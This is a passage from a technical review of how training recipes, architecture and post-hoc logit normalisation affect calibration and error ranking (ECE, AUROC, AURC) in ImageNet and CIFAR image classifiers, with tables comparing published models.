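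Calibration can improve without this sacrifice. Focal loss cut ResNet-110's ECE from 0.041 to 0.016 and left its AUROC almost unchanged. Two other techniques raised ResNet-110's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.908 to about 0.937 and more than halved its ECE. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that still work well after a small disturbance, and stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several points in training. One of Galil and colleagues' three successful ViT recipes used sharpness-aware minimisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation does not protect against the effects of label smoothing, though, since Xia and colleagues also used it to train their ViT-S/16.

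Even the length of training can matter. Zhu and colleagues found that in an ordinary run of ResNet-110, test accuracy kept rising in the last phases while AUROC fell. A developer who picks the most accurate checkpoint from such a run will get a worse confidence score than an earlier checkpoint would have given.

Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC, while Zhu and colleagues found that it caused a slight drop, for example from 0.908 to 0.892 for ResNet-110. The training recipes probably explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues applied temperature scaling to conventionally trained, overconfident networks, which need a temperature above 1. Such networks also tended to lose AUROC in Galil and colleagues' results, where the gains were mostly in underconfident networks.

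Label smoothing does not always leave a network underconfident. Xia and colleagues list both ConvNeXt and Swin as using it, yet in Hekler and colleagues' comparison ConvNeXt was underconfident and Swin was not. The rest of the training recipe, or the architecture, must also affect whether a network is underconfident.

### Distillation

Distillation also replaces the usual labels with softer ones, but it seems to improve confidence estimates. In Galil and colleagues' paired comparisons, it improved both ECE and AUROC more than any other training method they tested, including adversarial training and pretraining on more images.

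Students often had better confidence scores than their teachers, and some of those teachers were much worse on both AUROC and ECE, so the students cannot simply be copying good uncertainty estimates. In some pairs, the developers made the student by pruning the teacher, which means removing part of the network, and then trained what remained to match the original. These students tended to improve on only one of the two measures, so a different network seems to make a better teacher. Pruning without distillation brought no improvement.

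Galil and colleagues leave open why distillation works. One plausible reason is that a teacher's probabilities vary with the difficulty of the image. The target might be 0.98 for a clear photograph of a dog and 0.6 for a blurred one. Label smoothing assigns 0.9 to both, which discards the information about difficulty that a confidence score should reflect.

This explanation fits DeiT less neatly. The standard distilled DeiT is trained on only the teacher's top class, not its probabilities. It still gets some information about difficulty, because on a confusing image the teacher's prediction may differ from the label, and the student is trained towards both. Galil and colleagues plot their pairs without giving separate figures for DeiT, so it is unclear how large the distilled version's likely advantage is. The plain version still has the less promising recipe, which combines label smoothing,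 mixup and CutMix.

### One architecture with two sets of weights

PyTorch's catalogue allows a more direct check, because it has replaced the weights of some networks without changing their layers. Galil and colleagues measured three MobileNets from torchvision 0.10, which predates the newer weights. Cattelan and Silva later measured the same three designs. The accuracies show that two of them had new weights by then, while MobileNetV3-small's were unchanged. The last column is calculated from accuracy and AUROC, and lower values are better.

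| Network | Weights | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-small | original | 67.7% | 0.862 | 0.082 |
| MobileNetV3-small | original, measured again | 67.7% | 0.862 | 0.082 |
| MobileNetV2 | original | 71.9% | 0.861 | 0.068 |
| MobileNetV2 | newer | 72.2% | 0.817 | 0.075 |
| MobileNetV3-large | original | 74.0% | 0.869 | 0.059 |
| MobileNetV3-large | newer | 75.3% | 0.852 | 0.058 |

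MobileNetV3-small scored the same in both studies, so differences in method are unlikely to explain the differences in the other rows. The newer MobileNetV2 is 0.3 points more accurate, but its AUROC is 0.044 lower, about nine times the smallest gap that counts as evidence of a real difference. Its AUGRC is also worse, which makes it the poorer choice for most users who reject doubtful images. For MobileNetV3-large, the gain in accuracy roughly offsets the loss in ranking.

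With their original weights, the three designs have almost the same AUROC, between 0.861 and 0.869. Most of MobileNetV2's disadvantage came with the new weights, so someone who saw only the later measurements would wrongly conclude that its design is unreliable. Newer weights probably also explain why the larger ResNets are worse than ResNet-34 at ranking their errors.

The table cannot show which part of the newer recipe reduced reliability, because PyTorch changed several settings at once. Label smoothing is probably the cause, since reliability also fell when Xia and colleagues changed only that setting.

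### The reply from the architecture side

All these results show that a training recipe can make confidence scores better or worse. They do not rule out an effect of architecture, and some of the same experiments suggest one. When Zhu and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way with identical settings, AUROC still ranged from 0.908 to 0.932. This difference is smaller than the drop in AUROC caused by label smoothing, but larger than random variation between training runs would easily produce.

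Architectures may also differ in how much a bad training recipe hurts them. Label smoothing hurt ResNet-110 about 1.5 times as much as ConvMixer, and it added fewer confident errors to ViT-S/16 than to ResNet-50. The second comparison is weak evidence because ViT-S/16 used a different optimiser and trained for 300 epochs, while ResNet-50 trained for 120.

Xia and colleagues introduced that difference because, without heavy distortion of the training images, they needed sharpness-aware minimisation to get decent accuracy from a vision transformer trained from scratch, while a conventional optimiser was enough for the ResNet. A design can therefore influence reliability indirectly, by determining which training recipes work well enough for anyone to release the resulting model. If transformers need techniques that also improve or damage error ranking, users who download a transformer will get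 that effect too.

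## The view that accuracy decides once the confidence score is corrected

Cattelan and Silva argue that a low AUROC is usually the fault of the confidence formula, not of the network, as the explanations based on architecture and training recipe assume. They argue that the logits of most such networks contain enough information to flag errors, but that MSP is a poor way to extract it. If so, a developer could keep the network and replace the formula, and could choose between networks for selective classification by accuracy alone.

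Their main example is EfficientNet-V2-XL, the network with the lowest AUROC in Galil and colleagues' study. No threshold on MSP brings its error rate down to 2%, but with another formula applied to the same logits, it reaches 2% while classifying 55.3% of the images. ViT-B/32-SAM, which looked like the safer choice under MSP, classifies 36.2% at that error rate.

### The 84-model study

Cattelan and Silva tested every ImageNet classifier that PyTorch provided and several from the timm library, mainly ones that Galil and colleagues had highlighted. They drew 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images at random for tuning and measured performance on the other 45,000. They repeated the tuning and measurement for ten random draws. The correction left the weights and predicted labels unchanged, so it did not affect any network's accuracy.

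They compared six ways of computing confidence from the logits, with and without rescaling them first. For the new methods, they chose the settings that gave the lowest AURC on the tuning images, whereas ordinary temperature scaling fits T to the labels.

### How logit normalisation works

The best method overall was logit normalisation, which has one setting, an exponent p (not a probability). It works as follows.

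1. Centre the logits by subtracting their mean, μ, from each one.
2. Compute the p-norm of the centred logits, a measure of their overall size. To do this, raise the absolute value of each one to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root.
3. Divide the largest centred logit by this norm. The result is the confidence score, and no softmax is involved.
4. Try the whole numbers from 0 to 10 as p on the tuning images and keep the one with the lowest AURC.
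5. If no p improves on MSP, keep MSP.

As a formula, the score is

confidence = maxᵢ(zᵢ − μ) / (Σⱼ |zⱼ − μ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the norm is the ordinary length of a vector. A higher p gives the largest logits more weight and makes the small ones almost irrelevant. The best value of p was usually 5 or 6.

Centring matters because adding the same number to every logit changes the norm but not the softmax probabilities. Training therefore does not determine the average logit. That average was close to zero in most of the 84 networks, but centring clearly helped the few where it was not.

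Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives the first of two images a logit of 10 for one class and 3 for each of the other 999. It gives the second image 12 for one class, 11 for a close rival and 3 for each of the other 998. The first image has a clear winner and the second is nearly a tie, but MSP ranks them the wrong way round:

- For the first image, the top class has a weight of e⁷, or 1,097, relative to a weight of 1 for each of the others. MSP is 1,097 / (1,097 + 999), or 0.52.
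- For the second, the top class has a weight of e⁹, or 8,103, and the rival e⁸, or 2,981. MSP is 8,103 / (8,103 + 2,981 + 998), or 0.67.

The first image loses nearly half of its probability to 999 classes that have about 0.0005 each. Normalisation with p = 5 gives these classes almost no weight. Centring turns the first image's logits into 6.993 and 999 values of −0.007. The fifth powers of those small values are negligible, so the norm is 6.993 and the score is 1.00. The second image's centred logits are 8.983, 7.983 and 998 values of −0.017. Its norm is (8.983⁵ + 7.983⁵)^(1/5), or 9.81, and its score is 8.983 / 9.81, or 0.92, so this near-tie now ranks below the first image's clear winner.

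### Other ways to read the logits

Several simpler formulas would also rank these two images correctly. One is the margin, the largest logit minus the second largest, which is 7 for the first image and 1 for the second. Another is MSP with a low temperature, which gives probabilities of 0.999 and 0.88 at T = 0.5.

The table compares such methods on EfficientNet-V2-XL and VGG16, an older network for which MSP already works well. Lower NAURC is better. The last column gives the average improvement in NAURC across the 84 networks, counting losses and gains below 0.01 as zero.

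| Confidence score | NAURC, EfficientNet-V2-XL | NAURC, VGG16 | Average gain, 84 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 | – |
| Largest logit, unnormalised | 0.768 | 0.338 | 0 |
| MSP, T fitted to the labels | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| MSP, T fitted to AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Margin | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| Largest logit, normalised | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

Normalisation is essential, because the largest logit on its own ranks errors much worse than MSP does. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, fitting T the usual way recovers only about a third of the gain from normalisation. The best T for ranking was generally below 1.

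Cattelan and Silva explain why normalisation does slightly better than a low temperature. Lowering T enough to remove the influence of unlikely classes also reduces the influence of some plausible alternatives to the predicted class. Normalisation removes the influence of unlikely classes while suppressing the plausible alternatives less, because powers grow more slowly than exponentials. The margin goes further than either method and ignores all but the two highest-scoring classes.

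None of the methods noticeably improved VGG16, and normalisation made it worse, so the last step of the procedure restores MSP.

### What changed across the networks

NAURC improved by more than 0.01 in 58 of the 84 networks (69%). Wide-ResNet-50-2's AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.875 and MobileNetV2's from 0.817 to 0.859. The 69% figure may not hold for classifiers in general, because most of the 84 networks come from one library and many of those share a training recipe.

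The table covers the same networks compared earlier. "After" refers to the normalised score, or to MSP where normalisation did not help. Some of the corrected figures are calculated from the others using the formulas for AURC and NAURC.

| Network | Accuracy | NAURC before | NAURC after | AURC before | AURC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| ShuffleNetV2 x0.5 | 60.6% | 0.219 | 0.216 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
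| MobileNetV3-small | 67.7% | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| ShuffleNetV2 x1.0 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.193 | 0.103 | 0.102 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.2% | 0.281 | 0.195 | 0.109 | 0.089 |
| ShuffleNetV2 x1.5 | 73.0% | 0.286 | 0.197 | 0.106 | 0.085 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| MobileNetV3-large | 75.3% | 0.219 | 0.187 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
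| ShuffleNetV2 x2.0 | 76.2% | 0.282 | 0.178 | 0.089 | 0.068 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 0.322 | 0.168 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 0.234 | 0.166 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 81.6% | 0.359 | 0.167 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.9% | 0.263 | 0.167 | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-152 | 82.3% | 0.256 | 0.159 | 0.058 | 0.042 |

After correction, the fifteen networks rank in the same order by AURC as by accuracy. Before correction, nine of the 105 pairs were in the opposite order. For example, MobileNetV2 now has a clearly better AURC than the less accurate ResNet-18, and Wide-ResNet-50-2 has a better AURC than ResNet-50.

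Correction changed error ranking even more. Among the ResNets, MobileNets and ShuffleNets, excluding Wide-ResNet-50-2, the more accurate network had the worse NAURC by over 0.01 in 39 of 66 pairs before correction. After correction, this happened in none of them, and the more accurate network had the better NAURC by over 0.01 in about 40 pairs. The apparent conflict between accuracy and error detection in these three families came from the MSP confidence score.

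Cattelan and Silva report that after the confidence score is corrected, the rank correlation between accuracy and AURC across all 84 networks is extremely close to 1. They found the same pattern for coverage at a fixed accuracy target.

### Underconfidence as the cause

Cattelan and Silva had expected normalisation to work by correcting overconfidence. They reasoned that unusually large logits might mark images where the network had overfitted, so dividing by the norm would lower the confidence of predictions that were likely to be wrong.

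Their results contradicted this. Networks that gave many images a probability above 0.999 tended to rank their errors well already and gained little from normalisation. The networks that gained most had less extreme confidence scores, and EfficientNet-V2-XL and Wide-ResNet-50-2 were underconfident. Overconfidence can be harmless for ranking because it may raise every score without changing the order.

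Underconfidence need not change the order either, so the explanation depends on which classes receive the missing probability. Cattelan and Silva propose that these networks give too much of it to very unlikely classes, as in the first image of the worked example. In EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and below together had about twice the weight of the second-ranked class in the softmax, so MSP depended more on these roughly 900 implausible classes than on the strongest rival. Normalisation reduced their combined weight to about 2% of the second-ranked class's.

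Cattelan and Silva argue that some networks needed no correction because the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the best possible score when the softmax probabilities are the true chances of each label. Training to minimise the ordinary loss moves the probabilities towards those true chances, which leaves little for a different formula to improve. Training recipes tuned for top-1 accuracy lose some of this match, and Cattelan and Silva suspected that the cause was methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing and mixup.

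Xia and colleagues tested this suspicion on the networks they had trained with and without label smoothing. Normalisation largely restored selective classification in the smoothed ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16 but had little effect on the unsmoothed versions.

They consider the underconfidence account incomplete, however, because it doesn't explain why normalisation, by reducing the influence of small logits, should affect right and wrong answers differently. They start from the finding that, in a smoothed network, wrong predictions have higher top logits than right ones with the same MSP. Normalisation penalises high top logits. Ignoring the small logits, a top pair of 5 and 4 and a top pair of 10 and 9 both give an MSP of 0.73, but with p = 5 their normalised scores are 0.94 and 0.91. The second prediction, which is more likely to be wrong in a smoothed network, now ranks lower. Unsmoothed networks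 lack this pattern, so normalisation can't improve their ranking in this way.

This is the better explanation of the two, because it identifies a measured difference between right and wrong answers and predicts which networks will benefit. But only the ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16 experiments isolate the effect of label smoothing. The 58 networks that improved also differ in other parts of their training recipes.

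PyTorch's replacement weights are also consistent with this account. Normalising the logits of the newer MobileNetV2 brings its AUROC almost back to the 0.861 of the original weights, and the newer MobileNetV3-large regains about two thirds of the AUROC it had lost. The newer recipe therefore seems to have made MSP less effective on these networks much more than it damaged the information in their logits. Because the newer weights are also more accurate, they are the better choice once the score is corrected. The newer MobileNetV2, for example, has an AUGRC of 0.067 after correction, compared with 0.068 for the original weights.

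The recipe view and the formula view are therefore compatible. The recipe can explain why MSP fails in particular networks, and normalisation can correct the failure without retraining.

Normalising the logits during training is a different technique from normalising them afterwards, and it can reduce accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained this way with default settings reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, while one trained with label smoothing reached 76.9%. Normalisation after training cannot cause such a loss because it does not change any predicted label.

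### What accuracy does not settle

Accuracy and AURC correlate almost perfectly, in part because AURC itself depends on accuracy. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the area under the accuracy-coverage curve.

With a NAURC of 0.17, a network has an AURC of 0.071 at 75% accuracy and 0.052 at 80%. To match the lower AURC, the less accurate network would need a NAURC of about 0.08, but the lowest among the 84 networks is 0.147. Once every network has a reasonable confidence score, a five-point accuracy gap therefore determines which has the lower AURC. Near 80% accuracy, however, a NAURC difference of only about 0.02 can offset a one-point gap. The 84 networks range from 57% to 89% accuracy, and over such a wide range the correlation can be almost perfect even if the less accurate of two networks with similar accuracy sometimes has the lower AURC.

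ViT-B/32-SAM has a slightly better AURC than DenseNet-121 (0.076 against 0.078), although it is less accurate (73.7% against 74.4%).

Accuracy is a weaker guide to how well a model's confidence ranks its errors. ViT-B/32-SAM, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, has an AUROC of 0.875 and needs no correction. MobileNetV3-large is 1.6 points more accurate but reaches only 0.864 after correction, and this AUROC gap is about twice what could easily arise by chance from the choice of test images. EfficientNet-V2-XL is nearly 12 points more accurate than ViT-B/32-SAM, yet its corrected AUROC is 0.874 and both models have an NAURC of 0.169. EfficientNet-V2-XL has a much lower AURC, 0.034 against 0.076, only because it makes fewer errors.

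The pattern extends to the larger version. ViT-B/16-SAM has an AUROC of 0.882 at 80.2% accuracy, while EfficientNet-V2-L reaches 0.879 after correction at 85.8%.

PyTorch's own ViT-B/32 suggests that something besides accuracy and the SAM recipe is involved. It has the same basic design as ViT-B/32-SAM but was trained with a different recipe. Correction raises its AUROC from only 0.856 under MSP to 0.874, almost the same as the SAM version's. Convolutional networks of similar accuracy have slightly worse NAURC even after correction, at 0.178 for ShuffleNetV2 x2.0 and 0.187 for MobileNetV3-large, compared with 0.172 for PyTorch's ViT-B/32. The ShuffleNetV2 gap is too small to be strong evidence, and the networks were trained differently, but the corrected results do not rule out an effect of architecture.

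Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, object that any score computed from the logits can miss information held in the layer before them. Their method, CANARY, adds a second score from that layer to MSP. They tested it on two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same layers and pretraining data but different fine-tuning. On ordinary ImageNet images, MSP's AUROC was 0.878 for the first version and 0.865 for the second. On altered or unusual images, CANARY added 0.0008 for the first and 0.0042 for the second. The network with the weaker MSP gained more, which fits the idea that MSP quality can vary without any change in the architecture. Shin and Kim's main comparison covers 19 other scores but not the normalised logit, so it does not show whether CANARY would still help after normalisation.

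### Comparing networks before or after tuning

A developer who compares networks by MSP may reject a good one because of a fault that takes minutes to fix. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend comparing networks after simple tuning, as other researchers had proposed for calibration.

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found in *Post-Hoc Reversal* that adjustments made after training can reverse the ranking of models in other settings too. They trained ResNet-18s of different widths on a version of CIFAR-10 in which about 40% of the labels were wrong. Individual networks had the lowest test error at a width of about 10. When the researchers averaged weights from several points in training and combined several runs, the best width was about 50. They recommend choosing models by their performance after such adjustments. Their evidence supports this principle more than it supports the specific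 case of correcting confidence scores, because averaging and combining networks change the predictions and the reversals were strongest with noisy labels.

Comparing after tuning makes sense for someone who will tune. The scores before tuning still matter to developers who use a library's default confidence, because they get the uncorrected ranking. These scores are also more useful for studying training recipes, since comparing corrected scores would hide most of the damage from label smoothing. Published benchmarks could easily report both.

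Correcting the ranking does not make the percentage shown to users accurate. The normalised logit lies between 0 and 1, but it is not a probability. Cattelan and Silva also put normalised logits through a softmax with a fitted temperature, which produces probabilities. This ranked errors well, but the average ECE was 0.108, compared with 0.131 for plain MSP and 0.030 for ordinary temperature scaling. An application that needs both a trustworthy percentage and good rejection would have to compute two scores. It might then reject an image labelled "80% confident" while accepting one labelled "75%", and its designers would need to explain or hide the discrepancy.

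### Users without labels or logits

Tuning p takes few labelled images. The average gain across the 84 networks was 0.067 with 500 images, or one for every two classes, and 0.069 with 5,000. Methods that also fit a temperature lost more of their gain with the smaller set. The gain from softmax on normalised logits, for example, dropped from 0.068 to 0.058.

Even the choice of p matters little within a sensible range. Fixing p at 5 for every network gave an average gain of 0.068, though p = 2 gave only 0.015. These averages count losses as zero, which assumes that the user knows when to keep MSP. The labels are therefore needed mainly to decide whether to normalise at all. Normalising can make the confidence score worse, as in SqueezeNet 1.0, a small convolutional network whose NAURC rose from 0.234 to 0.275.

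A user with no labels can look for indirect signs of whether normalisation will help. Training with label smoothing suggests that it will, and a large share of probabilities above 0.999 suggests that it will not. Neither sign is reliable enough to replace a test on labelled data. The margin between the top two logits needs no tuning, and *Know When to Abstain* (2025) found that it generally outperformed MSP. But the margin also gave worse results than MSP on VGG16, so using it carries the same risk as normalisation.

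Anyone who must keep errors below a set rate needs labels even if they don't tune p. Without labels, they can reject the least confident fifth of the images but cannot measure how many of the remaining answers are wrong. Enough labels to set a threshold for a 2% error rate are usually enough to tune p as well.

Some services return probabilities but not logits. The procedure still works if the service returns the probability of every class. The logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant shared by all classes, and centring removes that constant. The user can therefore take logarithms, subtract their mean and continue from the second step. The method fails if the service returns only the top five classes or rounds small probabilities to zero, because the mean and the norm are calculated from all 1,000 values.

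## Whether architecture still matters when training is matched

If architecture determines reliability, different designs should still differ in reliability after identical training, whereas most of the difference should disappear if the training recipe determines it. This is hard to test because nearly every released design comes with its own recipe. Researchers have either compared pairs of released networks that are alike in some respect, such as size or training data, or trained thousands of designs with a single recipe.

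### Matched pairs of released networks

Hesse and colleagues scored 326 ImageNet networks on nine qualities. These are accuracy, calibration, number of parameters, three kinds of robustness to altered images, how evenly a network treats the classes, whether it relies more on objects than backgrounds, and whether it relies more on shape than texture. The nine do not include a measure of error ranking.

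To see what influences each quality, they compared pairs of groups in which every network in one group had a counterpart in the other. The table gives the average calibration error for four of these comparisons. It uses their combined score of ECE and adaptive error, which is not comparable with ordinary ECE.

| Comparison | Pairs | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks against transformers | 46 | 0.0048 | 0.0046 |
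| Convolutional networks, ImageNet-1k against ImageNet-21k | 14 | 0.0048 | 0.0026 |
| Transformers, ImageNet-1k against ImageNet-21k | 16 | 0.0046 | 0.0027 |
| Ordinary layers against B-cos layers | 12 | 0.0033 | 0.0115 |

Hesse and colleagues' figures show no real calibration advantage for transformers, although the researchers conclude that transformers do better on almost every quality. The calibration scores of convolutional networks and transformers differ by 0.0002, which is not statistically significant. This is less than a tenth of the standard deviation across the networks, which is 0.0027 when the best and worst tenth are left out. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k is associated with a gap ten times as large.

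They left out convolutional designs from before 2020 and paired networks whose sizes differed by at most a million parameters. They did not match the training recipes, so they advise caution. Some networks appear in several pairs, so the 46 pairs contain less information than 46 separate experiments would. Scores also differ widely within each group, which the averages do not show. Among convolutional networks, RegNetY-800MF scores 0.0017 and ConvNeXt-B 0.0089. Among transformers, LeViT-256 scores 0.0022 and FastViT-SA24 0.0089.

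The B-cos result better supports the view that architecture matters. B-cos layers replace a network's ordinary linear operations with operations that encourage its weights to align with the input, which makes its decisions easier to interpret. B-cos networks have more than three times the calibration error of their ordinary counterparts. But a different team trained them, so the training recipes may also differ.

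Differences in training recipe can badly distort comparisons between architectures, as ShuffleNetV2 shows. The narrower versions, x0.5 and x1.0, have calibration errors of 0.0028 and 0.0031, while the wider ones, x1.5 and x2.0, have errors of 0.0143 and 0.0133. PyTorch trained the wider versions with its newer recipe, which is more likely to explain the jump than the 50% increase in channels from x1.0 to x1.5. As a result, DeiT-S, at 0.0043, looks much better calibrated than ShuffleNetV2 x2.0 but somewhat worse than x1.0.

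### Accuracy as a guide to calibration

Hesse and colleagues describe the link between accuracy and calibration error inconsistently. In one passage they report a negative correlation, meaning that more accurate networks tend to be better calibrated. In another they leave accuracy out of their list of qualities that correlate significantly with calibration error.

Their table gives a correlation of −0.12 (p = 0.03), so the first statement is correct by their own threshold of 0.05. But a network's rank on accuracy accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in its rank on calibration, which makes accuracy nearly useless for predicting this score. When they split the networks by type, the correlation was positive for convolutional networks and negative for transformers, and neither was significant.

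### The dispute over pretraining data

The large effect of ImageNet-21k conflicts with Minderer and colleagues' finding that more pretraining data had no consistent effect on the calibration of the BiT ResNets. Differences in the choice of networks, temperature scaling or the error measure might explain the conflict.

The choice of networks matters a great deal. The table gives scores for several designs from Hesse and colleagues' full list.

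| Design | ImageNet-1k only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.0027 | 0.0040 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.0052 | 0.0046 |
| MobileNetV3-large | 0.0026 | 0.0020 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT version in the last column) | 0.0021 | 0.0012 |
| ResNet-101 (BiT version in the last column) | 0.0023 | 0.0011 |
| DeiT III-L | 0.0031 | 0.0024 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0038 | 0.0011 |

The five convolutional designs here are among the 14 pairs in the matched comparison, but they improved by an average of only 0.0004. The average over all 14 is 0.0022, so the other nine must have improved by an average of about 0.003. Eight of those nine are ConvNeXts, whose ImageNet-1k versions were poorly calibrated to begin with. The apparent benefit of more data for convolutional networks therefore comes mostly from ConvNeXts. Minderer and colleagues tested no ConvNeXts, so the two studies conflict less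 than their summaries suggest.

Some pairs also differ in their training recipe. The ResNets' counterparts are BiT models, and a different team trained the ViT-B/32 in the last column. Even a pair from one developer may differ in recipe, because the network pretrained on the larger dataset is then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, often with its own settings.

A change of training recipe alone can produce an effect of this size. The full list includes a ViT-S/16 with the same layer design and size as DeiT-S, also trained only on ImageNet-1k. It scores 0.0018, against 0.0043 for DeiT-S, and that gap is larger than the average improvement with ImageNet-21k.

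Temperature scaling probably explains less. Hesse and colleagues don't mention using it, whereas the BiT figures that Minderer and colleagues emphasise were calculated after scaling. Pretraining might change only a network's overall confidence, and scaling would remove that change. But Minderer and colleagues found no consistent effect of data on calibration in general, and the scaled figures are only their clearest example.

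They do show elsewhere that temperature scaling can reverse which training recipe is better calibrated. They trained copies of one network, EfficientNet-B4, with different amounts of label smoothing and tested them on images with increasing levels of corruption. At every level, a copy trained with smoothing had the lowest ECE before scaling, but the copy trained without it had the lowest ECE afterwards. Comparisons of unscaled scores can therefore favour a recipe that does worse once temperatures are fitted.

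The error measure adds uncertainty because it combines ECE and adaptive error. For convolutional networks it falls to 54% of its former value, which could mean that ECE fell by about 70% while the adaptive error stayed the same, or the reverse.

The adaptive error is also a weak test on ImageNet. With 15 equally full bins, each bin holds about 3,333 images, but each class has only 50. Nearly all of those 50 land in the top bin, along with more than 3,000 images from other classes. That bin averages predictions with 99% confidence and predictions with almost none, so overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others.

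### Three recipes on 19 networks

Hesse and colleagues also compared recipes while keeping the layers fixed. In 2021, Ross Wightman, Hugo Touvron and Hervé Jégou published three recipes called A1, A2 and A3, which combine a modern optimiser, heavy distortion of the images and a different loss. They differ mainly in length, with 600 passes over the training data for A1, 300 for A2 and 100 for A3. For 19 convolutional designs, checkpoints exist for all three recipes and a standard one. The table gives the combined calibration error for some of them.

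| Network | Standard | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0021 | 0.0034 | 0.0027 | 0.0063 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.0023 | 0.0028 | 0.0029 | 0.0078 |
| RegNetY-32GF | 0.0026 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0022 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.0132 | 0.0028 | 0.0023 | 0.0024 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.0044 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 | 0.0048 |
| Lowest and highest of the 19 | 0.0015–0.0132 | 0.0021–0.0052 | 0.0021–0.0033 | 0.0022–0.0137 |

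Hesse and colleagues conclude from the averages that longer training improves calibration, but three networks account for about three quarters of the improvement from the standard recipes to A2: EfficientNet-B4, SENet-154 and ResNet-50d, a modified ResNet-50. All three had unusually poor standard checkpoints. The five plain ResNets, from 18 to 152 layers, became worse calibrated under A1 and A2.

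The last row is more directly relevant to architecture. The worst score is about nine times the best with standard recipes, which vary from network to network, but 1.6 times the best with A2. Most of the spread among these 19 designs disappears when they share that recipe, as expected under the recipe view.

Architecture seems to matter under A3, although A3 is a shared recipe like A2, under which architecture seems to matter hardly at all. The worst calibration error under A3 is six times the best. ResNet-152 and RegNetY-32GF are about equally well calibrated with the other recipes, but with A3 the ResNet's error is 3.5 times the RegNet's. Chance may explain part of the variation, since each score comes from one checkpoint. EfficientNet-B3 has the largest error under A3, while the next size down has an error of 0.0040 and the next size up 0.0024, a pattern that is hard to attribute to the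 design.

These recipes look worse when measured by ordinary ECE. For the five plain ResNets, average ECE was 0.040 with standard training, 0.085 with A1 and 0.103 with A2, so the confidence percentages from the A2 versions are off by about ten points on average. Yet the combined score for the same five networks rose only from 0.0021 to 0.0026 with A2, because the adaptive error fell while ECE more than doubled. The two measures rank A1 and A2 in opposite order.

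The loss may explain the high ECE. A1, A2 and A3 treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and convert each logit z into a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose a network gives the right class a logit of 3 and each of the other 999 classes a logit of −5. This formula gives a probability of 95% for the right class and 0.7% for each of the others. A softmax gives the right class only 75%, because its probabilities must sum to 1 and the other 999 classes together take a quarter. A network trained this way can look badly underconfident when software applies a softmax to its logits, even if the probabilities it was trained to produce are well calibrated.

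### Thousands of designs with one recipe

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, took the opposite approach and held the recipe fixed while the design varied. They used NATS-Bench, a public collection of small convolutional networks built for research on automated architecture search. It has two parts:

- In the first, every network repeats one small block with six connections, and each connection is one of five operations, such as a 3×3 convolution or a skip. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are really different. Each network trained for 200 passes over the data.
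- In the second, the block stays the same and the number of channels varies. Five layers can each have one of eight widths, from 8 to 64 channels, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 networks. Each trained for 90 passes.

Tao and colleagues count 117,702 networks, which are 39,234 designs each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120. ImageNet16-120 is a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and images 16 pixels wide.

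Architecture clearly affected calibration in one experiment. Widening every layer from 8 channels to 64 raised ECE on ImageNet16-120 from about 3% to 8%, but had only a modest effect on CIFAR-10. As total network size increased, ECE kept rising on ImageNet16-120, whereas on CIFAR-10 it rose over the first few size groups and then fell, so larger networks were not consistently worse calibrated across the two datasets.

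The lower end of that rise is uncertain because ImageNet16-120 has only 3,000 test images. Splitting them evenly into 15 bins gives 200 per bin. In a bin with a true accuracy of 50%, chance alone produces an average gap of nearly 3 points between confidence and measured accuracy. Noise could therefore account for most of an ECE of 3%, but not of 8%.

Among good designs, the choice of architecture made much less difference. Tao and colleagues ran three search algorithms on the first part of the collection, first to maximise accuracy alone and then to maximise a score that strongly favoured calibration. On CIFAR-10, the best algorithm found a network with 93.9% accuracy and 4.2% ECE when searching for accuracy, and one with 93.6% accuracy and 3.9% ECE when searching for the score. Searching thousands of designs for better calibration thus lowered ECE by 0.3 points, which could be noise on a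 test set of this size. When Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-110 on the same dataset, changing only the loss to focal loss lowered ECE much more.

Among networks with at least 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, calibration improved with accuracy, but this did not hold across the whole collection. The shared training recipe may explain the pattern among the more accurate networks. If it pushes them all to an average confidence of about 98%, a network with 94% accuracy will be overconfident by 4 points and one with 91% by 7, so calibration would improve because accuracy rises while confidence stays the same. Accuracy and ECE add up to between 97% and 98.5% for all of the networks found by the search, which is consistent with this explanation.

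### Calibration as a property of a design

If good calibration were a property of an architecture, an architecture that was well calibrated on one dataset should be well calibrated on others. Tao and colleagues tested this with Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how consistently two rankings order pairs of networks. It is 1 if the rankings order every pair the same way and −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways.

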